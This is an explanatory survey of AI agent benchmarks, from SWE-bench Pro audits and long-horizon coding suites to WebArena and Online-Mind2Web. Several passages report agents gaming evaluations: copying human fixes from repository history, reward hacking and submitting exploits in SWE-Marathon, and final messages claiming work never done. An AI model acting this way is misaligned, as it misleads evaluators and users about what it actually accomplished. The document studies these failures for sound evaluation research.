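All three scored 5 to 16 points lower on the private code. Memorisation could be the reason, but the startups' code may be harder to work with, and the scores on it have margins of error of about six points. Some larger reported drops are artefacts. For example, Morph shows GPT-5 falling from 41.8% to 14.9%, but Scale Labs compares the same 14.9% with a public score of 23.1%.

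Agents could also get the answer during the test. The containers for the public tasks included the project's later history, so an agent with a command line could search it for the human fix and copy it. Morph cites a March 2026 bug report in which a user found Claude Opus 4.6 doing this in 21 of 100 tasks. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its version. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions this way.

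### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public tasks on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Unlike the audit of Verified, which covered only tasks that one model kept failing, this one began with a check of the whole public set:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
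2. AI agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing detail from one that a competent engineer would find in the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
3. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the problem statement, tests and human fix before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

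The "roughly 30%" in OpenAI's summary lies between the two counts. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in this depth, so both counts leave out any broken task that the filter did not flag. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more inclined to find fault.

OpenAI sorts the problems into four kinds. Three of them usually lower scores, and one raises them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
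| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce a detail of the human fix that the prompt doesn't mention | Down |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests check and that an engineer couldn't reasonably infer | Down |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Down |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass | Up |

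Another Open Library task has a misleading prompt. The agent must convert table-of-contents entries to text, and the prompt specifies the exact format, including the spacing. Its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail. Scale AI added detail to the prompts to prevent unfair failures like this one.

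The engineers and the AI agents agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose in 4.1%. Low-coverage tests are easy to miss because a wrong patch that passes them leaves no failure to investigate.

In May, Datacurve had reported that Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time, according to Morph. Datacurve and OpenAI both had commercial reasons to criticise Pro. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and OpenAI's newest model at the time of the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 64.6% on Pro, well behind the 80.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them or recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded.

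### Reading an 80% score when 30% of the tasks are broken

A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks and fails 144. The audit's counts put some limits on how many of those 144 tasks could be broken, but they don't give the exact number. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 30 points from the score or to blame the benchmark for all the remaining failures.

| | AI agents' count | Engineers' count |
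| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest possible score if no broken task could be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| Its possible score on the sound tasks | 73% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

The model's pass rate on the sound tasks is 100% if all its failures were on broken tasks, and the lower figure if it passed every broken task. The true rate is probably between these two figures, which are far apart. Two models scoring 75% and 80% differ by only 37 tasks, so broken tasks could easily change which one ranks higher.

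An 80% score also shows that a model can pass some broken tasks. The engineers counted about 69 broken tasks whose main flaw is that their tests are too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 others that the engineers considered broken. The explanations suggested for the flawed tasks in Verified, such as good guesses and overly harsh reviewers, apply here too. The model could also have copied fixes from the project's history.

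The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% gives at least 106 such tasks, if the score covers the original 731 tasks. Lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain them all.

The long-term rise is more robust. Going from 23.3% to 80.3% means passing 417 more tasks, which is more than the engineers judged broken. At least 168 of the additional passes must therefore be on tasks they didn't judge broken, although the looser limits helped and some of those tasks may still have lenient tests.

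### OpenAI's retraction and Scale AI's new version

At the end of the audit, OpenAI wrote, "We retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It argued that code and tests written for collaboration between people rarely make clean, self-contained tasks. It didn't name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

Scale AI doesn't appear to have answered the audit directly, but it released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026. Morph describes a validated public set of 642 tasks, in which the agent works offline, so it can't look up the fix on GitHub, and the grader runs its patch in a fresh environment. The new set has only 89 fewer tasks than the old one. OpenAI's reviewers judged 200 or 249 of the old tasks broken, so Scale AI must have repaired many of those or disagreed with the verdicts.

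Scale AI reports that the human fixes pass in all 642 tasks. This confirms that the tasks run properly, but it can't reveal the faults OpenAI described, because a human fix will usually pass tests written for it, however strict or lenient they are.

### What larger patches leave unmeasured

Even with perfect tests, Pro would measure how well an agent carries out a detailed specification. Developers often start with much less and have to work out what the user wants. Deng and colleagues recognise that real tasks can be underspecified, and they suggest grading code quality, security and maintainability in future. METR's maintainers rejected many patches on Verified for poor code quality even though the tests had passed, and Pro's grading can't detect that problem either.

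Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is meant to measure some of these qualities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has open-source maintainers write criteria for whether they would merge a patch, including requirements for its design. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, about half its reported score on Pro. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring scales, but a model with a high score on Pro can clearly still write patches that a maintainer would reject.

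Each task also ends after a single patch, so the agent never has to build on its own design. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) instead has agents build whole web products through a series of feature requests and grades only the finished product.

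## Software projects that take hours or days

Several benchmarks released in 2026 require agents to build whole programs or keep extending one, which can take hours. The agent works on code from a command line, as in bug fixing, so these benchmarks test agents on longer tasks without adding the difficulty of reading screens. They don't isolate the effect of length, though, because a bigger program also has more requirements and more tests to fail.

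### SWE-Marathon: one very large job

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) published 20 tasks that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve re-creating an existing library or tool, five involve cloning a web product such as Slack, and seven are in machine learning and optimisation. In one task, the agent must write a C compiler in the programming language Rust. In another, it must rebuild Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The reference version has about 216,000 lines of code. Agents get two to ten hours but aren't told the limit.

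Most tasks come with some visible tests that the agent can run as it works. The grade depends on stricter hidden tests, and the agent usually has to pass all of them. For the compiler, the grader compiles about 900 programs and checks that they behave as they do when compiled with gcc, a standard C compiler. It also checks that the submission isn't gcc in disguise. For three of the product clones, a second agent opens the finished product in a browser and tries to use it, and the grade is the lower of the two results. One Slack clone passed all the backend tests, but its users could not get past the registration window.

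Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts per task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. No combination passed more than 30% of its attempts. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose quickly, so these results from June 2026 may be a poor guide to what later models can do.

The attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, but a few very large runs raised that average. The median was 7.6 million and the maximum 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest were earlier parts of the conversation, which the scaffold sends to the model again at every step. The total therefore depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in Codex.

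Using more tokens didn't help either. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

### How the SWE-Marathon attempts failed

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed attempts at about half of the tasks. They set aside 220 that had crashed before the agent started or were too unclear to classify. Of the other 526:

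- 41.6% delivered code that didn't work.
- 31.4% ran out of time.
- 15.4% involved reward hacking.
- 7.6% stopped too early.
- 4.0% failed mainly because the agent checked its work badly.

GPT-5.5 also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures. This is only limited evidence that better testing by the agents would have helped, because almost any agent that submits broken code has failed to detect the problem.

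Some agents got stuck in loops, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the pass rate was 41.9% for attempts with the shortest streaks of identical calls and 3.2% for those with the longest. The repetition may be a symptom of being stuck on a hard task rather than the cause of the failure.

A separate audit of all 1,300 attempts found that agents tried some kind of exploit in 13.8% of them and submitted work containing a clear one in 10.2%. The rate of submitted exploits was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 132 submissions with a clear exploit passed, partly because the designers had used an agent to search for loopholes before release. But the audit can find only exploits that leave a trace, so some of the passes could still be undeserved.

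### SlopCodeBench: living with earlier decisions

Unlike a SWE-Marathon agent, software developers usually don't know the whole specification from the start. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with changing requirements, using 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program that meets the first specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and has to extend its own code. It doesn't see its earlier conversations, so it can learn about the existing program only from the code.

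In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code, without ever seeing the tests. The first version handles only Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must search by the structure of the code, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself.

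GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. No model passed all the checkpoints of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the newest requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at almost half of those, its program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. The agent may have broken something that used to work or left an old mistake unfixed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure two ways in which code can get worse even if it passes the tests. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function: one, plus one for each decision such as an "if". Each function gets a mass:

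mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose CC is above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. If the rest of the program consists of 25 functions, each with a CC of 3 and 16 lines, their combined mass is 25 × 3 × √16 = 300. The erosion is 200 / 500, or 40%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to its program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

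Agents seem to write messier code than humans do. Their code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written open-source Python projects, measured at up to 30 points in their history. The agents' code also got worse about five to seven times faster per step.

The comparison of speeds is rough because a human "step" is the gap between two sampled commits, while an agent's step adds a whole set of features. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on verbose code they had seen agents write, so the verbosity measure may detect agents' bad habits better than people's.

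Code quality also depends heavily on the instructions. The agents in the main results were told only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. The code started out much better but still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next.

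Cleaner code didn't lead to more passes. With the added instructions, the share of checkpoints that GPT-5.5 passed in full fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. This may overstate the drop, because the 14.8% comes from the model's best run. Still, the results give no sign that messy code was the main reason for the failures. Messy code might matter more in a project longer than eight rounds.

### The same milestones, alone and in sequence

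Low scores on SWE-Marathon and SlopCodeBench don't prove that length makes the tasks difficult, because the designers selected for difficulty. Orlanski and colleagues, for instance, dropped any problem that a leading agent could solve in one go. A better test is to give agents the same pieces of work separately and then in sequence.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as *EvoClaw*, tests agents on 98 milestones from the history of seven open-source projects. A milestone is a group of related changes, such as a new feature, and the human version averages 570 lines. In the separate condition, the agent starts each milestone from the human developers' code. In the continuous condition, it starts from the code it wrote for the previous milestones. Each project has 9 to 23 milestones, so no agent works through all 98 in a row.

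Scores fell from over 80% in the separate condition to 38% at best in the continuous one. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both conditions use the same milestones, so the difficulty of the milestones can't explain the drop.

Orlanski and colleagues describe these figures as pass rates, but they are actually a score that gives partial credit. It combines two measures:

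- *Recall* is the share of the new feature's tests that the agent gets to pass.
- *Precision* is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" counts those newly passing tests and "broken" counts old tests that now fail.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,200 old tests. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones has a recall of 100%, a precision of 51% and a score of 68%, even though it broke less than 0.3% of the old tests. A fall in the score can therefore exaggerate the damage to the program. But the strict pass rate, which counts only fully completed milestones, is much lower than the score. At best, it averaged 13.4% in the continuous condition.

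The two measures also help explain the fall. As the projects went on, agents kept making new features work at a fairly steady rate, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them, so faults accumulated. The researchers traced individual tests from the milestone where they first failed and found that failures carried over from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems. A bug in an early milestone could stop later tests from running.

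The continuous condition also gives the agent a longer history to track, which could explain some of the fall. Deng, Chen and colleagues examined how one agent managed its memory and found no sign that it was overwhelmed, so accumulated mistakes are the more likely explanation, at least for that agent.

### LoopsBench: why agents stop

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has longer sequences and a wider range of work. Its 112 tasks come from series of merged pull requests, university programming courses and code from successive research papers. Each task consists of units that depend on one another, with over 5,300 units across all tasks. To solve a task, the agent must pass the tests for every unit, and the tests for earlier units must still pass at the end.

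Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, solved 17% of the tasks in a single session. It solved 25%, the best result in the study, when an outer program restarted it on unfinished work. Some single-session failures therefore happened because the model stopped too soon on tasks it could have finished.

The scaffold seems to matter more for long projects than for short bug fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.5 scored higher in a minimal scaffold than in Codex. On LoopsBench, GPT-5.4 solved 18.8% of tasks in Codex and only 7.1% in mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold has more to do on a long project, such as summarising earlier work so that the model can still use it.

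Opus 4.7's lead warrants some caution because Li, Fang and colleagues used the same model, in the same scaffold, to write the instructions and many of the tests. They acknowledge that using a model this way may bias the tasks.

### Partial credit

If a task has hundreds of tests and a single failure means a score of zero, most attempts at long tasks will score zero. Such a benchmark can't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of their 46 tasks into subtasks and give credit for each. The tasks include repairing robotics software, reproducing experiments and playing long games, all from the command line, so the benchmark covers more than software engineering. The reward is a weighted average:

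R = (w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>r<sub>K</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>)

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. An attempt passes if R is at least 0.95.

Suppose a task has four subtasks and the last one counts double. One agent completes the first three and scores 0.8 on the last, so its reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.92. Another completes only the first subtask, so its reward is 1 / 5 = 0.2. A pass-or-fail grade would give both agents zero because neither completed the whole task.

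The researchers ran 17 models once on each task, and 491 of the 782 attempts (62.8%) made partial progress without passing. Only 50 passed, and the other 241 scored below 0.05, which is essentially no progress. Kimi K2.6 didn't pass any task, but it scored 0.94 on one and about 0.9 on three others. Grok 4.5 did best in the October 2026 results, passing 28.3% of the tasks with an average reward of 0.51. If a pass required a perfect score, its pass rate would be 19.6%.

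Partial credit can show progress before the pass rate rises, but a reward of 0.94 doesn't mean that the agent did 94% of the work, because the designers chose the subtasks and weights, and the last few points may be the hardest to get. A nearly finished program may also be of little use to a customer who needs one that works.

Partial scoring can also reward cheating. Desai and colleagues calculated partial scores for SWE-Marathon from the share of tests passed, but they warn that an agent caught cheating can still get a high partial score by gaming the other tests. They use these scores only to study failures.

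The limit of 90 minutes per task also affects the rewards. MiniMax M3 used the full 90 minutes on average, and even Grok 4.5 averaged 75, so many agents would presumably have got further with more time. The designers had also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within the same limit, so low scores were partly by design.

### How the work and cost compare with one bug fix

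*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 28 tasks from LoopsBench. When each agent worked alone, it used an average of 1.0 to 1.3 million tokens per bug and 11 to 16 million per LoopsBench task. The agents fixed 71% to 83% of the bugs and solved 7% to 25% of the LoopsBench tasks.

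From Verified to LoopsBench, the amount of code increases far more than the number of tokens. The reference solution averages 13 lines in Verified and 37,296 in LoopsBench. A few huge projects inflate the LoopsBench average, but the median is still about 5,000 lines, nearly 400 times the Verified average. A single agent used only 9 to 15 times as many tokens on LoopsBench as on Verified, partly because even a small bug fix takes a lot of searching, reading and testing. Agents also often gave up on a LoopsBench task, or ran out of time, long before they had written all the code.

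| Benchmark | Tasks | Size of the reference solution | Tokens per attempt | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 13 lines | 1.0 to 1.3 million | Roughly $2 per task |
| SlopCodeBench | 196 checkpoints | – | 2 to 6 million per checkpoint | $0.20 to $3.17 per checkpoint |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones | 570 lines | – | About $500 for a full run |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | – | 9.8 million | $3.60 to $26 per task |
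| LoopsBench | 112 | 37,296 lines | 11 to 16 million | Up to $11,354 for a full run |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Up to about 216,000 lines | 27.2 million | Up to hundreds of dollars per attempt |

The $2 for a bug fix is an estimate based on the average price per token in the sub-agent study. The $11,354 comes from the same study and is about $101 per task. At the average price, a lone agent's tokens would cost $20 to $30 per task. The $101 may be higher because agents start helpers to work in parallel, which raised the average to between 22 and 52 million tokens per LoopsBench task.

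### What high costs do to the error bars

The sub-agent study used only a quarter of LoopsBench because running all of it was too expensive. Its 2,124 runs across five benchmarks still cost $20,780. Desai and colleagues estimate that running SWE-Marathon with five attempts per task costs tens of thousands of dollars. Costs like these lead researchers to use fewer tasks or attempts, which makes the results less certain.

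The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent attempts. The true rate will usually be within two standard errors of the measured one. For an agent that passes 25% of its tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Number of tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.9 points |
| 112 (LoopsBench) | 4.1 points |
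| 46 (Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench) | 6.4 points |
| 28 (the LoopsBench sample) | 8.2 points |
| 20 (SWE-Marathon) | 9.7 points |

These errors are large enough to make most rankings uncertain. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 passed 13 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7, but that gap of 13 percentage points is only about one and a half times its standard error. *SWE-EVO* (2025), which presents 48 tasks in which agents carry out all the changes for a new software release, avoids drawing strong conclusions from small gaps between models for this reason.

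Repeating the same tasks reduces the error in an agent's measured pass rate less than adding new ones. SWE-Marathon gives each agent five attempts at each task, for 100 results per agent. Desai and colleagues treat these results as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points at a 30% pass rate. But if an agent always passes or always fails each task, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks, and the standard error is 10.2 points. The true standard error must lie between these two figures.

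LoopsBench results suggest that it could be near the higher one. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 28 of the 112 tasks in one attempt and only 30 at least once in three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success on every task, three attempts would have solved about 65.

Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. For a benchmark like LoopsBench, that could raise the cost of a full run above $45,000. A small benchmark is also more vulnerable to faulty tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. One broken task lowers the highest possible score by 0.2 points on Verified and by 5 points on SWE-Marathon.

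## WebArena and Online-Mind2Web: tasks in a web browser

Browser benchmarks test whether an agent can use websites the way people do, for example to look up an old order, post on a forum or filter job listings. The tasks are much smaller than a SWE-Marathon project. In WebArena, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, people need about two minutes per task. Real websites are hard to test on because they keep changing and don't come with tests that show whether the agent did what the user asked.

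### WebArena's copied websites

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a forum like Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab, and a content-management system where a shop's owner edits products and orders. They used open-source software and filled the sites with data sampled from real ones. The agent can also use a map, a calculator and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Everything runs in containers, and a script can reset the sites to the same starting state.

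WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. The tasks require the agent to find information, open a particular page, or change something. A few are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop doesn't list a phone number, so an agent told to find one should report that it can't.

The agent can receive each page as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text. Each element in the outline has a number, so the agent can press "Add to Cart" with a command such as `click [1582]`.

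### Posting a question on the forum

One task tells the agent to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the New York section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The grader then makes two checks:

1. It finds the latest post and checks that its address contains `/f/nyc`, which means that the post is in the right section.
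2. It opens the post and checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

An agent passes if it satisfies both checks, whatever steps it took. This is fairer than comparing its clicks with a person's, but the checks are still crude. For example, an agent that asked "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail, while one that posted an acceptable question twice would pass.

For questions, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning in GPT-4's judgement. In one exact-match task, the agent must name the customer who has cancelled the most orders. "Samantha Jones" passes, but "The customer is Samantha Jones" doesn't.

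### From 14% to about 70%

The best agent in the 2023 experiments, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of the students' failures were fairly minor, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on results at that stage. Zhou and colleagues at first told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible. With that instruction, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored only 11.70%.

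By January 2026, the best score on the original tasks was 71.2%, from *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), according to *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena* from the results tracker Wizwand. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 browser agent, scored 58.1%. The best recent score from a major developer is GPT-5.4's 67.3% in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. That score is on WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark that grades differently, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than the other two agents.

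### Corrections to the tasks and graders

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which adds 532 longer chores on the same websites, reviewed 229 of the original tasks and found annotation errors, such as ambiguous instructions, in 75 and grading problems in 59. It estimated that these faults would stop scores from rising much above 80%. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents another agent, corrected 71 tasks before testing it. In one, the stored answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21.

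*WebArena Verified* repairs the benchmark more thoroughly. Its developers, at the software company ServiceNow, audited all 812 tasks, rewrote unclear instructions and replaced the crude text matching. Agents must now answer in a fixed format, with a status code that distinguishes, for instance, "not found" from "permission denied". For tasks that change something, the new graders check the site's stored data. For the one baseline agent the developers tested, the revision reduced incorrect failing grades by about 11%.

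The old graders also passed some attempts they should have failed. *Environment Maps* (2026) found, while choosing a grading method, that custom checks like WebArena's passed some tasks in which the agent had made things up. The Verified graders caught these cases by inspecting the record of what the browser had sent and received.

The grading errors also affect the scores of a recent model, GPT-5.5. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran it on a 165-task subset with the original grader, then had people review every failure. The grader had missed between 9 and 14 successes in each of four set-ups, and correcting these raised the best result from 30.9% to 38.2%. The reviewers didn't re-examine the passes, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

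Even the corrected score is surprisingly low for such a recent model. The runs ended after at most 15 or 25 actions, but the higher limit made little difference, so the limit probably isn't the main reason for the low score. In the best set-up, agents that failed often scrolled back and forth, answered too early or left a form unfinished. A different scaffold might have prevented some of these failures.

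### Copied sites and live sites

Testing agents on copies of websites makes comparisons fair, because every agent can start with the same shop and the same orders. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because the content changes unpredictably and many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out.

WebArena's handful of copied sites can't represent the whole web, and they work more smoothly than real sites. *WAREX* added problems such as network failures and unexpected pop-ups to WebArena and two other benchmarks, and success rates dropped significantly.

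Copies can also be hard to maintain. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need.

Live sites are realistic, but tasks on them go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection based on real websites, and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. They also had to leave out sites with strong bot protection, so a live benchmark covers only sites that agents can access.

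Researchers cannot reset a live shop after an agent has bought something, so ClawBench blocks the final submission. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, appointments and job applications. The best of the seven models first tested completed 33.3% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's *ClawBench* (2026), a page on a site that tracks benchmark results.

### The "illusion of progress"

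In early 2025, several developers reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy. They built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In one, the agent must find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The researchers class a task as easy if a person needs at most 5 steps, medium if 6 to 10, and hard if 11 or more. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of the tasks.

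The researchers ran six agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and told them not to use Google. At least two people judged each run from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers also tested an automatic judge, WebJudge, on the same runs.

| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebJudge | Runs with the same verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
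| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Operator and Browser Use had both scored close to 90% on WebVoyager. Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The differences among these four agents are well within the margin of error.

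The new tasks are harder, the agents couldn't use Google as a shortcut, and people judged the results instead of a lenient model. Browser Use's drop from about 90% to 30% therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of its earlier successes were false. "Illusion of progress" also fits some agents better than others, because Operator and Claude 3.7 succeeded about twice as often as SeeAct. On the easy tasks alone, Operator scored 83.1% and Claude 3.7 scored 90.4%.

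Operator's most common mistake, which caused 57.7% of its failures, was using the wrong filter or sorting option, or none at all. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

### How far to trust a model's verdict

Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* advertises human grading of all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs for $3,500. WebJudge is a cheaper alternative that uses a language model. The model first lists the task's key requirements, then picks out the screenshots that seem relevant, and uses both, along with the list of actions, to judge whether the agent succeeded.

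WebJudge is not given the agent's final message, because these messages often describe things the agent hasn't done. WebVoyager's judge is given the message, and as a result it passed many runs that should have failed. When both methods used o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, WebJudge agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's method on 78.7%.

Across the six agents, about 61% of runs were failures, so a judge that failed every run would agree with people about 61% of the time. That baseline makes an agreement rate of 85.7% less impressive. A judge can also get an agent's overall success rate nearly right while misjudging many individual runs. WebJudge's estimate of Operator's success rate was only 3 points too low, but WebJudge disagreed with people on 49 of the 300 runs. The table's figures imply that it failed 29 successful runs and passed 20 unsuccessful ones.

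Judges can be more accurate when they have more evidence. NavEval, introduced in *WebRetriever* (2026), also examines the requests that a page sends to its server, which can show whether a filter was applied. It agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three of the older agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. Some of the improvement may come from NavEval's underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much stronger than WebJudge's o4-mini.

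WebArena's coded grader also often gives different verdicts from people. Xue and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a separate project in which people judged WebArena runs. They judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 55.1% of its runs, but WebArena's grader passed only 30.8%. Across all the models, people judged about a fifth of the runs that the grader passed to be failures.

Carefully written code can grade tasks more accurately than a model, though. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 computer-use tasks. Coded checks that read the exact state of each program matched people's verdicts on 113 tasks, and a model judge matched them on 95. Such checks are rarely possible on a live website, because researchers can't read its database.

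### Online-Mind2Web scores since 2025

The best reported scores are now above 90%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, compared with 70.9% for the agent in its Atlas browser. The company behind Browser Use reports 97.0% for its newest agent.

These figures don't have the same standing as the original 61.3%. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, Browser Use built its own judge and OpenAI used a different one, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The highest score that the site labels as human-evaluated is 78.7%, for an agent called Navigator. Its developer, Yutori, reported scores from both people and WebJudge for four agents:

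| Agent | People | WebJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.5 ranks last when people judge the results and second when WebJudge does, so the choice of judge can change the ranking as well as the scores. The scaffold can also affect results. GPT-5 scored only 42.3% in a run published by HAL, a Princeton project that evaluates agents.

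Agents have clearly improved, since the best human-evaluated score rose from 61.3% to 78.7%. Without human evaluations of the newest agents, it is harder to say how much they have improved since. The websites have also changed, and Xue and colleagues planned to replace tasks that stopped working, so even human-evaluated scores from different dates may not cover exactly the same test.

### BrowseComp: searching without changing anything

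BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, also has agents search the live web, but each task is a question with one short answer. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes the questions as reverse-engineered, because the writer starts from an obscure fact and works back to clues that are hard to search for. In an invented example, the question might give a footballer's year of birth, his brother's profession and the town where he scored his last goal, and ask for his name. The agent may have to open many pages, but the grader only compares the final answer with the stored one.

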